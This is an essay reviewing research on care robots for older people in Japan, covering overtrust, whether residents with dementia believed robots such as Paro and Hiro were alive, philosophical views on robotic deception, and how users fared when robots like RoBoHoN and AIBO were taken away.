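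A later paper, *The Development of Overtrust*, examined how overtrust builds up over time. In the study, 110 people, averaging 25.6 years old, went through 28 uses of a robot that prepared food. Beforehand, some saw a video of it working well and others saw it fail, and some read enthusiastic reviews while others read disappointed ones. Studying repeated use makes sense because people may check less after each success. But the participants were imagining a 28-day safari, so their mistakes had no real consequences, and a care home resident taking actual medication might be more careful.

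Researchers working with older people have mostly studied how a robot's errors affect trust. In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) chose a scenario in which a social robot administers health supplements, because people might care more about a mistake there than about a slip in conversation. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) summarises a similar experiment, in which older adults liked a robot that behaved kindly and touched them, but trusted it significantly less after it made an error with medication, however humanlike it was.

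This is the best evidence against the fear that a robot's charm makes older people overlook its mistakes. They could like the robot and still trust it less after a serious error, but they had to notice the error first. If a robot brings the wrong tablet and the resident doesn't notice, she has no reason to trust it less. People with dementia are the least likely to notice such errors, and they seldom take part in these experiments.

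In a related experiment, Giorgi and another group of colleagues (2023) had Nao, a small humanoid robot, talk to 30 people aged 60 to 80 about vitamins and other supplements in a laboratory that looked like a living room. Nao gave some of them plain information and others a recommendation. People who trusted it more were more willing to comply, and the type of advice made no difference. Trust scores therefore give some indication of what people will do. To measure over-reliance, however, the researchers would have had to include some bad advice and count how many people took it.

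### What do older people say about trust?

Standard trust questionnaires may not match how older people think about trust. In the study *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, older adults watched Stretch, a household robot, do two domestic tasks. They filled in three standard trust questionnaires, discussed them with the researchers, and later saw the robot fail at a task. Questions about whether the robot was genuine, sincere or moral didn't fit their ideas of what would make them trust it.

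That suggests they were thinking mainly about performance trust. But Stretch is essentially a pole with a gripper on a wheeled base, and few people would wonder whether it was sincere. They might be more likely to wonder after three months with a robot that asks how they slept.

How researchers define trust can also determine the answer in advance. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 people at a nursing home, only five of them residents, about a robot that would take residents to their therapy sessions. Participants picked the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. The trust card defined trust as a firm belief that someone or something is reliable, which leaves out most of relational trust.

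In interviews for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older adults and caregivers feared that care might come to depend too heavily on devices. Professional caregivers gave the example of an assessment that used data from a wearable sensor and disregarded what the patient said about her own health. Some older people were afraid of the technology itself. One imagined Pepper coming over to say hello and tearing someone's arm off. Pepper is not designed to lift anything heavy, so this looks more like undertrust, which the robot's big eyes evidently did not prevent.

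There is better evidence about what Japanese people want from care robots. In *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, the economist Cowen (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Bertrand Achou and colleagues, who surveyed 4,314 people aged 55 to 75 online. Each person chose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. In one, humans provided all the care. In the other, robots and information technology provided a substantial share of the care in one area, which the researchers picked at random from communication, monitoring and help with moving around.

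Sixty-five percent preferred the home with the technology. On average, people were willing to pay 8 percent more than the typical nursing home fee for it. Acceptance was highest for help with moving around, lower for monitoring and lowest for communication.

Communication robots, which designers have worked hard to make lovable, do the job that prospective residents least want a robot to do. This counts against the idea that Japanese people would happily rely on machines for company. The preference may also be sensible, because a robot that lifts residents out of bed saves them from depending on a tired care worker, while one that talks to them might replace someone they would rather talk to.

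However, the survey didn't measure trust. Someone could want a robot to lift them without trusting it, perhaps because being lifted by a stranger is embarrassing. The respondents were also younger than most nursing home residents and were imagining what care they would want in the future. Their attitudes might change by the time they need care, since people who already knew about care robots were more accepting of them. Someone who has few visitors in old age might also welcome a robot they would have turned down when younger.

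Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* describes a Chiba University survey of 4,890 older adults, relatives, care workers and robot developers about home-care robots. About 80 percent of the users said they were willing to share personal data. This is closer to relational trust, since the data could reach people who misuse it. Whether users were too willing depends on what companies do with the data, which respondents could only guess.

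### Why is it hard to overtrust a seal?

Paro moves and cries, but it doesn't give advice, answer questions or remind residents of anything. However attached residents become to it, they can't be misled by a wrong instruction from it, such as a reminder to take the wrong pill. The over-reliance rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that users follow, is undefined for Paro because it gives no wrong outputs to follow.

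This leaves only a little room for excessive performance trust. A resident might think that Paro would call for help if she fell, and so get out of bed less cautiously. The Paro studies don't report anything like this, though they weren't designed to detect it. A resident might also believe that Paro is alive, but that is a mistake about what Paro is, and doesn't by itself mean that she relies on it for anything.

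Confiding in Paro is fairly safe too, since it can't repeat what it hears. The main risk is that someone nearby will overhear.

A talking robot is different because its words can be wrong. When Palro gives a wrong answer in a quiz, people laugh or argue. But the RoBoHoN user who wanted a warning about the gas would be relying on it for her safety. If it warned her correctly for a year, she might reasonably stop checking the stove, and she would then be at risk if the internet connection failed.

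## Did residents think the robots were alive, and was that deception?

Some residents with dementia took a robot for a living baby or animal, at least for a while. Many others cared for one just as tenderly while knowing it was a machine, and some went back and forth. Researchers seldom asked people what they believed, so nobody knows how common each response was. It is also hard to say when such a mistake amounts to deception, because philosophers disagree about what counts, and care workers and relatives often encouraged the mistake.

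### Six ways of responding to a robot

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia met a robot in person. Four of the studies took place in Japan.

The reviewers listed design features that might make a robot seem alive. Some imitate a living body. The humanoid Nao sways slightly when it isn't talking, as if it were breathing, and other robots blink or have a simulated heartbeat. Other features make the robot seem to want company, as when a robot cat rolls onto its back to be tickled. Most of the robots also resemble a familiar creature, with purrs, barks or childlike gestures. Stiff movements and hard plastic make a robot seem less alive. Wang and colleagues suspect that baby schema misleads people by stirring their feelings before they can think, but the studies don't have enough evidence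 to show which features cause false beliefs.

They then sorted people's responses into six patterns:

- Treating the robot as a body that can be ill, hungry or dead. One robot dog moved but didn't respond to people, and a resident called it "dead, poor old sod".
- Giving it a sex or an age. Someone guessed that Pepper was 11 or 12.
- Reading its mind. A man called Max decided from Paro's coos and nods that it liked him, and offered it a high five.
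- Giving it a role, such as pet, child or student.
- Worrying about it and looking after it. One woman on a puréed diet enjoyed feeding a robot cat.
- Changing their minds about what it was.

People without dementia do most of these things too. They call a ship "she" or say the printer hates them, and nobody takes this as a sign of confusion. Wang and colleagues therefore don't count such remarks as proof of a false belief.

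Some people changed their minds about whether a robot was alive, so an answer given once may not hold later the same day. In a Swedish study, one person with severe dementia recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, partly because it purred and seemed to breathe. Care workers in another Swedish study said that most residents knew their robot pets weren't real, but often thought otherwise once the robots moved. A patient in a Canadian hospital asked Paro whether it was a friendly little seal, told it "I love you", and remarked while scratching its tummy, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

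The review probably understates how often nursing home residents think the robots are alive. Wang and colleagues could tally dementia severity for only 164 people, and just 22 of them had severe dementia. Several of the studies suggest that people in the later stages are the most likely to be mistaken. Almost all the evidence also comes from researchers' and carers' impressions of what people believed.

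Only seven of the 26 papers describe how people were first introduced to the robot. In four, facilitators said it was a robot. In two, they left the question open or varied the story. People introducing Sanne, a robot in Denmark, called it a floor cleaner seven times, a cat six times and simply "it" five times. In the seventh study, from Japan, staff treated the robot as a human baby.

This gap makes the residents' remarks hard to interpret. If a woman strokes Paro and asks what it eats, she may have misunderstood the robot, or she may have believed a care worker who told her that a seal was coming to visit.

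None of the 26 papers mentions a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what the robot was. The researchers who took Pepper to British retirement villages did explain how its show of emotion might mislead people, but they had screened out anyone with a poor memory. Debriefing is harder with someone who may forget it, but researchers should still report whether they did it.

### The crying baby in Hyogo

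The Japanese study in which staff treated the robot as a baby was a trial of Hiro, the faceless doll. *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence* (Sumioka, Yamato and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which involved 21 residents of a nursing home in Hyogo Prefecture. Their average age was almost 87, and all but two had raised more than one child. The researchers randomly gave 11 of them Hiro and the other ten a similar robot with a smiling face, ears and fingers. They hoped people would imagine Hiro's expressions and so enjoy it more.

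A care worker and an experimenter brought the robot to each resident's room, treated it like a baby and gave it to the resident to soothe. The experimenter then set up a video camera and left. About a minute later he phoned the care worker, who told the resident that the experimenter needed help and asked her to look after the baby. The call was part of the procedure, and the experimenter was outside, watching on a monitor. The care worker left half of the residents alone with the robot and stayed with the others without joining in.

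The robot's cries and laughs came from 91 recordings of a one-year-old. Every few seconds, a program chose one according to the robot's "emotional state", a number from 1 (negative) to 4 (positive). The state started at 1, so the robot usually began by crying. Whenever a sensor detected lifting or rocking, the program raised the state by one. It also made a random adjustment, which raised the state half of the time, lowered it 30 percent of the time and otherwise left it unchanged. Under these rules, a resident's rocking helped to make the robot laugh, but a robot that nobody moved would still spend nearly half its time in the happiest state in the long run.

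Nine of the 11 residents with Hiro held it for the full five minutes, as did six of the ten with the other robot. The difference could easily be due to chance. All 15 cared for the robot in some way, such as by caressing it, rocking it, singing to it or talking to it.

Many residents knew that Hiro was a doll or a robot. One woman exclaimed that it had no eyes or mouth and remarked that it was sturdy. Someone else asked for "the doll's name". Noticing the missing face didn't stop residents from playing along. Another resident also pointed out the missing eyes and mouth, yet reported that the babbling robot had said its name was Kentaro.

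Two residents with severe dementia seemed genuinely confused. When Hiro cried, one of them said, "I can't breastfeed him." The other repeatedly touched her robot between the legs and tried to undress it when it cried, and a care worker thought she was checking its nappy. Wang and colleagues describe this second incident as involving Hiro, but the woman was holding the robot with a face. Each group had one confused resident, so the study provides no evidence that removing the face makes such mistakes less likely.

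Even these two cases are uncertain. The woman who said she couldn't breastfeed the doll may have been joking, and the woman who pulled at the clothes may have been curious about what was underneath. But Sumioka and colleagues had watched both women, and their interpretation is more natural. The number of confused residents could also be higher than two, because the researchers didn't report asking anyone what they thought the robot was, and three of the 21 had difficulty speaking.

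The crying also upset some residents or led them to reject the robot, and residents talked less to robots that cried more. A few residents, mostly women, enjoyed dealing with the crying. Sumioka and colleagues recommend that such robots generally avoid expressing strongly negative emotions, or adjust them to the user. This is sensible, because a false belief matters more when it makes someone worry. In a British study of robot cats that Wang and colleagues review, some people thought the meows were requests and became distressed when they couldn't work out how to help.

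### A question answered with a question

At home, a relative may have to decide on the spot what to say about a robot. Inoue, Wada and Shibata (2021), in *Exploring the applicability of the robotic seal PARO*, asked seven families to use Paro at least three times a week, for one to three months, with a relative who had dementia. The seven people with dementia were 87 on average, and six had moderate or severe dementia. Wang and colleagues quote relatives who presented the robot by saying, for example, that Paro had arrived, was saying hello or was looking at the person.

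One woman asked, "Is this child a seal?" Her son or daughter answered by asking whether she knew where "this child" had come from. She said, "I wonder maybe somewhere cold?"

The phrase "this child" probably sounds stranger in English than it did in Japanese. Japanese speakers often use *kono ko*, literally "this child", for pets and favourite dolls, so the phrase does not show that the mother thought Paro was a person. She may have been asking whether Paro was a live seal, or whether it was meant to be a seal, as a visitor to a toyshop might. "Yes" would be a truthful answer to the second question.

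The relative avoided saying anything false and gave the mother something pleasant to think about. But the reply assumed that Paro had a home, and the mother named the home of a real seal. The literal answer was a workshop in Nanto City. If she had asked because she wasn't sure whether Paro was alive, the conversation made it harder for her to find out. Inoue, Wada and Shibata concluded that careful assessment should come before families use Paro at home.

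### Does anyone need to be deluded to benefit?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the benefits of robot pets depend on this kind of mistake. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he objected to giving robot pets to lonely old people, using the robot dog AIBO as his main example.

Sparrow argues that owners can share a walk with a dog, be kind to it and receive its affection because the dog has experiences, whereas a robot has none and can only imitate affection. He thinks people could love a robot as they would a dog only if they believed, at least subconsciously, that it loved them back. The most important benefits of a robot pet would therefore come from a delusion, and he thinks people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

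He calls this a weak duty and accepts that some self-deception is useful or even virtuous. The duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. He judges designers more harshly, arguing that they act unethically if they intend or can foresee the delusion. He doesn't object to robots as entertainment, and compares giving one to an old relative with giving them a television or a spinning top.

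To show why illusory happiness isn't enough, Sparrow imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are dancing at balls and skiing downhill. They would be delighted, but he thinks few people would accept this as a response to their loneliness, even if the grandparents agreed to it. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) later argued that robots would in practice reduce the human contact old people get, because care providers are under pressure to save money.

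Many of the residents in Hyogo knew that they were holding a doll, and care workers still saw them smiling. This counts against the claim that people must be deluded to benefit. Sparrow could consistently reply that the residents were merely entertained, but that would make the doll as acceptable as most other recreation in a care home.

His other possible reply is that they believed subconsciously that the robot was alive. This makes his theory very hard to test, because a resident who calls Hiro a baby would count as deluded, and so would one who sings to it while calling it a doll. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, offers a better explanation. He argues that people can bond with robot pets without the sentimentality that Sparrow deplores, and draws on philosophers' work about feelings for fictional characters. People weep when a character in a novel dies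 without believing, even subconsciously, that a real person has died.

Some benefits don't depend on residents feeling that the robot is alive. Sparrow himself accepts in a footnote that a robot pet could give people something to talk about with each other, which is roughly what happened when Wada and Shibata kept two Paros in a care house.

Sparrow's premise still has some support. *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia* (Shoesmith et al., 2024) lists seeing Paro as a live being among the ways it seems to help hospital patients. So the illusion may help some people, even if others benefit without it.

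Sparrow's argument also needs adjusting for severe dementia. He assumed that owners would consciously know their pet was a robot, and thought that robots able to pass for real animals were a long way off. But a fairly simple robot doll was convincing enough for the woman who seemed to check its nappy. She can hardly be at fault for failing to see the world accurately, so any blame belongs to the people who designed the robot and those who gave it to her.

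### Who was deceiving whom?

Philosophers define deception in different ways, so they could agree on the facts of the Hyogo study and still disagree about whether the robot deceived anyone. Wang and colleagues summarise several of these definitions.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey hold that creating the illusion that a robot has a mind is deceptive in itself, because robots have no thoughts or experiences. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper think a robot deceives someone only if its design leads that person to believe it is a real human or animal. Mark Coeckelbergh thinks the user, the robot and the people around them create the illusion together, much as a magician and an audience do.

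John Danaher defines robotic deception as a misleading impression that a robot creates through its signals. His 2020 paper *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes three types. A robot might mislead someone about the outside world, for instance by announcing a bath that isn't happening. It might seem to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, or it might hide an ability that it has, such as recording a conversation. Danaher considers hiding an ability the most serious type and describes it as a form of betrayal. He doesn't think that merely appearing to have feelings is best understood as deception.

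The definitions lead to very different verdicts on the two Japanese cases.

| View | The baby robots in Hyogo | Paro and the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Deceptive for everyone, including those who called the robot a doll | Deceptive whatever she believed |
| Sorell and Draper | Deceptive for the two confused women at most | Deceptive only if she took Paro for a live seal |
| Danaher | Imitated feelings, so not best called deception | The same |
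| Coeckelbergh | An illusion made by the robot, the care worker and the resident | An illusion made by Paro, the relative and the mother |

The Sharkeys' standard seems too broad, since it would also rule out glove puppets. But they rightly insist elsewhere that researchers should consider the person who holds the false belief as well as the designer's intentions. The woman who worried about breastfeeding would have been just as worried if nobody had meant to mislead her.

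Sorell and Draper's definition handles puppets well but misses people who know a robot is a machine and still believe it understands them, a mistake that could matter a great deal. I Advance Senior Care's *Seal makes splash with seniors* describes a Japanese dementia ward where a resident named Taneko Suzuki greets a Paro called Fuko. "She remembers me," Suzuki says, and adds that she feels light and happy when the robot understands her feelings. An employee says that some residents see Fuko as a pet, while for Suzuki it's like a child. Suzuki might be making this mistake, knowing that Fuko is a machine but believing that it understands her. The belief is fairly harmless with Paro, but it would encourage relational trust in a robot that talked and kept recordings.

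Danaher tolerates imitated feelings because he thinks people have to judge inner states by consistent behaviour, in robots as in each other. This works for an observer who can watch long enough to notice that the robot baby never eats, grows or falls ill. Someone with a failing memory may not remember the baby from one day to the next, so each time they meet it, its crying is good evidence of distress.

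His category of hidden abilities is more useful. The robot with a face had a small camera inside its head, which Sumioka and colleagues didn't use. If they had switched it on, a resident who believed she was holding a baby could not have suspected that it was filming her. The same applies to a resident who doesn't realise that a student is listening through Telenoid.

Coeckelbergh's view describes both cases most accurately. In Hyogo, the designers used a real infant's voice, the care worker introduced the word "baby", and the residents drew on decades of experience as parents. In the home study, the mother invented the cold place to answer a relative's question. The two women who treated Telenoid as a child also had some encouragement, because the people speaking through it often used a voice changer to sound younger. Chang and Šabanović (2013) likewise found that therapists and users' own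 interpretations influence what Paro does for people. They quote Shibata's remark that Paro doesn't need every function itself, because interaction can add to them.

But knowing who contributed doesn't settle who was responsible. Unlike the audience at a magic show, the resident in Hyogo didn't know that she was in a performance, and she was the only person in the room who couldn't have stopped it. The clearest falsehood in the study was an ordinary human one. A care worker told her that the experimenter needed help and that the robot, which only cried, was a baby who needed looking after.

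### Is it a kind lie?

A care worker might reply that such falsehoods are common in dementia care, and that many are kind. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. She expected him back soon and felt calmer. Carers also encourage people to get dressed by telling them that their family is coming.

Rebecca Dresser, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, ranks these practices. Distraction and changing the subject are the mildest, followed by going along with what the person already believes. She considers an outright lie acceptable only as a last resort to protect someone from harm. Other writers ask whether a deception respects the person's dignity and suits their mental abilities.

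The relative's question about where Paro came from is near the mild end of Dresser's scale. It went along with the mother's own thoughts, and she seems to have been comfortable with the answer she reached. The kind-lie defence applies fairly well here. The main doubt is that nobody needed protecting, since the mother had asked a calm question and "It's a robot that looks like a seal" might have interested her just as much.

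The defence is much weaker for the baby robots. The husband's lie relieved his wife's distress, but a crying robot gives a resident a new problem to solve. The procedure was also to treat the robot as a baby with everyone from the start, not only after the truth had failed. Part of the benefit went to the staff, who suggested five minutes as the shortest session that could reduce their workload. That is a legitimate aim in a country short of care workers, and staff also reported that a resident who usually wandered and behaved aggressively sat quietly with the robot. But a lie told to reduce workload needs a different justification from one told to calm a frightened woman.

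The American nursing researcher Sandra Petersen defends a broader version of this practice in Quartz's *Robots could save the world from its aging problem*. She weighs the risks of letting someone believe Paro is real against the benefits, as she would for any treatment, and says she has not found a case where the risks were greater. She thinks people who worry about it don't understand how serious dementia is.

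Petersen is right that a principle about honesty can seem fussy when someone is terrified every evening. But her comparison depends on evidence about both Paro's benefits and the harm from false beliefs. The benefits are small and uncertain, and researchers have seldom looked for the harm. They have asked even less often what people with dementia think, although Wang and colleagues point out that many people with mild dementia can still explain their views.

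### Make-believe and mistaken belief

Wang and colleagues propose a different test, based on how a person comes to treat a robot as alive. They use dual-process theory from psychology, which distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 is fast and automatic, so a listener who hears a cry thinks "that baby is unhappy" without deliberating. Type 2 is slower and checks whether the impression makes sense, for instance when the listener notices the seam on the baby's back.

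Everyone has the fast response to a lifelike robot. A visiting grandson who hears Hiro cry may reach out to steady its head, then feel silly. If he goes on rocking it to amuse his grandmother, he is engaging in make-believe, because he has corrected his first impression and chosen to play along. She might be doing the same. But if she hears the cry, feels that a baby needs her and never corrects that impression, she holds a false belief without knowing it. Wang and colleagues consider only this last case a problematic deception.

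This explains why one person's beliefs can fluctuate. The purring robot cat triggers the same fast response every day, but the person's ability to correct that response varies with tiredness, illness and the course of the dementia. The proposal also doesn't treat tenderness as a symptom. A resident in one of the British studies felt sorry for a robot and immediately corrected herself: "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!"

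However, this is a theory about what people think, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it. The reviewed studies mostly recorded what people did, and a woman pretending to soothe a baby looks much like one who believes she is doing so. Some residents may neither pretend nor believe. The mother who wondered whether Paro was a seal, for example, may not have had a settled opinion or felt much need for one.

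Giving up food or sleep for the robot might be a better sign that someone believes it is alive than the way they stroke it. Someone who is playing will usually hand the doll back when lunch arrives, but someone who believes it's a hungry baby may refuse to eat until it has eaten, or lie awake listening for it. Care workers are well placed to notice this behavior, and could also use it to recognize when a belief has started to do harm.

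Wang and colleagues suggest that facilitators check how clearly the person is thinking that day and introduce the robot in simple terms that hint at how it works, such as by mentioning the sensors in Paro's whiskers. They also suggest that facilitators may go along with a person's own mistaken idea, but should not plant or feed one. By this last standard, the relative who answered a question with a question did reasonably well, although the announcements that Paro was "saying hello" are more doubtful. The staff in Hyogo did not meet the standard, because they planted a mistaken idea before the robot had made a sound.

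Researchers could easily test whether the pretence was necessary by repeating the Hyogo study, with staff telling half the residents "this is a baby" and the other half "this is a robot with a baby's voice, would you like to hold it?" If both groups held and enjoyed the robot for equally long, there would be no reason to tell anyone it was a baby.

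## Did users become dependent, and what happened when the robot was taken away?

People can miss a robot even when they know it is a machine. In the main Japanese study of this question, most of the older people who gave back a talking robot said they missed it for a week or less. But one woman was still lonely without it two months later, and her caregiver said she was screaming more at night. The study is good evidence that people grew attached to the robot, but much weaker evidence that they became dependent on it, because the researchers didn't measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived.

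### Thirteen people give back a robot

For *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues lent RoBoHoN, Sharp's small talking humanoid, to people who lived alone in the northern suburbs of Osaka. They analysed data from 11 women and two men, with an average age of 83.4. Twelve lived in their own homes and one had a private room in a nursing home. Two of the women had no relatives, and the other participants' relatives visited about once a month. The average MMSE score was 24.9 out of 30, slightly above the usual cut-off for probable dementia.

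People could talk to the robot at any time of day. It said good morning and good night, sang, danced with its arms and talked about topics such as food and the weather. The researchers took it away after 32 to 134 days. They gave people questionnaires then and again two months later, when they also interviewed each person and someone who knew them well.

The researchers measured attachment with the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire, in which people rate 30 statements from 1 (does not apply to me at all) to 7 (applies very much). The answers produce two scores, one for anxiety (worry that others won't be available or won't respond) and one for avoidance (discomfort with being close to others or depending on them). Low scores on both suggest that a person feels secure in relationships.

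Participants filled in the standard version, about people, and a new version about robots. For example, the researchers changed "I do not often worry about being abandoned by acquaintances" to refer to robots. Participants also rated some simpler statements from 1 to 5.

| Measure | When the robot left | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel close to RoBoHoN" (1–5) | 4.69 | 4.62 |
| "I feel lonely" (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.77 |
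| "I am satisfied with my relationship with RoBoHoN" (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| Avoidance towards robots (1–7) | 2.96 | 2.53 |
| Avoidance towards people (1–7) | 4.29 | 4.26 |
| Anxiety about robots (1–7) | 2.30 | 2.82 |
| Anxiety about people (1–7) | 2.22 | 2.49 |

The rise in loneliness was the only statistically significant change. People felt almost as close to the robot after two months without it as on the day it was taken away. The other results are less certain. Anxiety about robots rose by half a point, for instance, but a study of 13 people may be too small to show whether that change was real.

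Avoidance was significantly lower towards robots than towards people at both times, perhaps because a robot makes few demands. An 84-year-old woman said she could talk to RoBoHoN about anything, because even if she said something wrong, it wouldn't tell anyone else. This is as clear a statement of relational trust as any in the Japanese studies, but she was partly mistaken, because the robot sent her speech to a remote server for transcription and the researchers were collecting conversations to improve the robot.

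### From no time at all to more than two months

In the interviews, one person said she hadn't felt lonely at all without the robot. Five had felt lonely for one to three days, four for about a week, and three for a month or more.

The 80-year-old who reported no loneliness said she didn't think much about RoBoHoN, and her daughter was surprised that she remembered it. An 83-year-old may even have been relieved, because she had accidentally set a morning alarm on the robot and worried about when it would next speak. Others said that housework, day care or health problems soon took their minds off it.

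An 86-year-old woman found the first week without the robot hard. Two months later she still thought of it about seven times a day and hoped it would come back. Her neighbour lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal, and her daughter considered buying a RoBoHoN.

An 89-year-old woman felt lonely for a month after the robot was taken away. Judging by her age and her refusal to take the MMSE, she is probably the woman who told Nagata and colleagues that the robot was the only thing she could talk to. She said "separation is inevitable," but she wanted a series of encounters to look forward to.

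The most serious case was the 83-year-old woman in the nursing home. She had screamed and yelled every day before the robot came. Her caregiver said she did so more often after it left, especially at night, and that staff hadn't realised how much talking to it calmed her. While she had the robot, she talked more to staff and other residents but also became more aggressive towards some of them, apparently because she felt it was cheering her on. The caregiver didn't want it back, partly because returning it might make things worse.

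This woman is the most likely case of dependency in the study, because both having the robot and losing it may have harmed her. But the only evidence is one caregiver's account. Nobody counted her screams, and since she already screamed every day, she could have got worse for another reason.

The length of the loan doesn't explain who struggled without the robot. The three people who felt lonely longest had kept it for about four months, but an 85-year-old man who also had it for about four months missed it for one day.

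None of the 13 regretted having had the robot. Two months later, ten still thought of it as more than a machine, describing it as a brother, a grandchild or someone waiting at home. It also still influenced what some of them did. The woman in the nursing home still got up and opened her curtains on time, as the robot used to ask her to. Another woman got herself to eat when she had no appetite by imagining that it was watching.

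### Did losing the robot harm people, or only end a benefit?

Average loneliness rose by a full point after the robots were taken away, but Yamazaki and colleagues have no ratings from before the robots arrived, so they can't tell whether users only lost a benefit or ended up lonelier than they began. Suppose Mrs Abe rated her loneliness at 3 before she got a robot, 2 while she had it and 3 after it left. She lost a benefit and ended up where she began. Suppose Mrs Endo's ratings were 2, 2 and 3. She would have been better off if nobody had lent her a robot. Yamazaki and colleagues would have the same two ratings for both women, 2 with the robot and 3 after it left.

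Nagata and colleagues did measure loneliness before their 16-week loans, and seven of their nine participants appear to be the same people as in the other study, judging by age, sex and test scores. Their loneliness fell by a median of only two points on a scale from 20 to 80, which could have been due to chance. This makes Mrs Endo's story a little more likely, but the two studies used different scales and their samples are too small to settle the matter.

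The study also had no comparison group, so loneliness might have risen over those two months anyway, because of illness or the pandemic. Relatives and staff saw less of a change than the participants did. Their ratings of how lonely the older person seemed rose only from 2.53 to 2.80, which was not significant.

The rise in loneliness is also less certain than its p-value of 0.009 suggests. That value means a change at least this large would occur about nine times in a thousand if nothing had really changed. But Yamazaki and colleagues tested seven ratings, including those by relatives and staff, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value of about 0.007 or less, so this result narrowly misses the threshold.

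If the rise was real, the three people who missed the robot longest cannot account for all of it. An average rise of one point among 13 people totals 13 points, and three people can add at most 12, since nobody can rise by more than four points on a scale from 1 to 5. At least one person who reported getting over the robot within a week must therefore have rated themselves lonelier two months later. Some people may have been lonely without connecting it to the robot, or may have forgotten how long they had missed it.

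Yamazaki and colleagues left five of their 18 original participants out of the analysis. Two had withdrawn, and three bought their own RoBoHoN when the loan ended. The buyers never lived without a robot, so the researchers couldn't study how losing it affected them. These three may have been among the most attached, in which case the results understate how much people would suffer if they couldn't keep one.

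In *Use of Robotic Pet in a Distributed Layout Elderly Housing with Services*, Hori, Kato and colleagues lent Paro on and off for seven months to a housing complex for older people. Three residents with cognitive problems had fewer behavioural symptoms when Paro was there and more when it was away. Because Paro was lent more than once, a single unrelated event is less likely to explain this pattern. But the pattern involves only three people, and staff knew when Paro was there and found their work lighter. It also doesn't show whether the residents were becoming dependent on Paro or just losing a benefit when it left, since symptoms would rise in its absence in either case.

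### Getting the robot back

Five of the Osaka women apparently got RoBoHoN back after their two months without it. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) describes their next year and a half with it. They were then aged 85 to 90 and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis.

Four of the five women wanted to keep the robot at the end. Judging by her age, hearing loss and family, one of the four seems to be the woman who had thought about it seven times a day. She used it every day, although she sometimes blamed its silences on an imaginary animal that she believed was persecuting her. The fifth woman gave the robot up because its conversation was repetitive.

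The women wanted to keep the robot even without a lasting improvement in their mood. Several were less lonely after four months, but this didn't last, and one woman's depression scores rose as her kidney disease got worse. The women mostly valued small things, such as a greeting or the weather forecast. Someone can want these every morning without being harmed by losing them, as with a favourite radio programme.

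### When Sony stopped repairing AIBO

Japan had already seen a much larger separation that no researcher had planned. Sony stopped making its robot dog AIBO in 2006 but kept a repair clinic open until March 2014, according to The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral in Japan a send off for robot dogs* (2018). Sony closed the clinic because spare parts had run out, according to the Nippon.com article *Japan’s Robots*. AIBO's owners were ordinary customers, not care home residents, and many had lived with their robot dogs for years.

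Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony engineer, founded A-FUN, which began repairing old AIBOs in 2014. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed him and Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the company with him. She recalled that owners had expected AIBO never to die, because it was a machine with replaceable parts. Many disappointed owners threw away their broken dogs before A-FUN offered repairs. Others have paid as much as $700 for a repair that might not work. They also get upset if the repairers remove scratches, which they see as a record of their life with the dog.

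A-FUN needs parts from five or six donor AIBOs to refurbish one dog. Before staff dismantle the donors, a Buddhist priest holds a memorial service for them at a temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. About 800 AIBOs had received one by April 2018, according to National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*. CGTN's *Robot dogs mourned at funeral in Japan* reports that 114 dogs at that month's service wore tags showing their family and home town, and that one owner wrote of tearing up when deciding to say goodbye.

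*Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno's anthropological account of a service that spring, describes soft smiles among a crowd of about 50, in which A-FUN's staff outnumbered the owners. Palro, the tabletop robot that leads quizzes in care homes, recited the closing sutra. The priest liked jokes and thought that play was central to being human. White and Katsuno argue that people enjoyed treating AIBO as alive without settling whether it was. This fits Rodogno's comparison with fiction better than it fits Sparrow's talk of delusion. However, the anthropologists drew mainly on the priest, engineers and other enthusiasts, and the owners who posted their robot dogs to the temple and stayed at home may have been sadder.

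Kamino and colleagues also interviewed 13 owners of newer robots, aged 31 to 76. One had chosen Sony's new robot dog because she feared losing a real one, and now feared that Sony would stop supporting it. Several owners were stockpiling parts. But most owners, many of them older, worried more about what would happen to the robot if they died first. One woman described her anxiety about this, then laughed and said she turned her robot dog on and off whenever it suited her.

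These owners were clearly attached to their robots, but they didn't describe losing sleep, skipping meals or giving up friends because of them. They were probably keener than most, because the researchers had met them during earlier fieldwork among robot owners.

### Did the robots replace people?

A robot could reduce human contact if its owner came to prefer it to people, or if relatives and staff visited less because they thought the robot was enough company. The Japanese studies have some evidence about the first possibility and almost none about the second.

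Several people in Osaka said RoBoHoN had brought them closer to others. The 84-year-old who trusted it to keep her secrets said she used to be shy and work silently on a colouring book at her day centre. After talking to the robot, she was happy to be spoken to, and still was after it had gone. Another woman enjoyed hearing a friend on the phone comment on the robot's responses, although the two stopped talking about it after it left. Some participants invited people round to meet the robot. Yamazaki and colleagues suspect this was partly a novelty effect.

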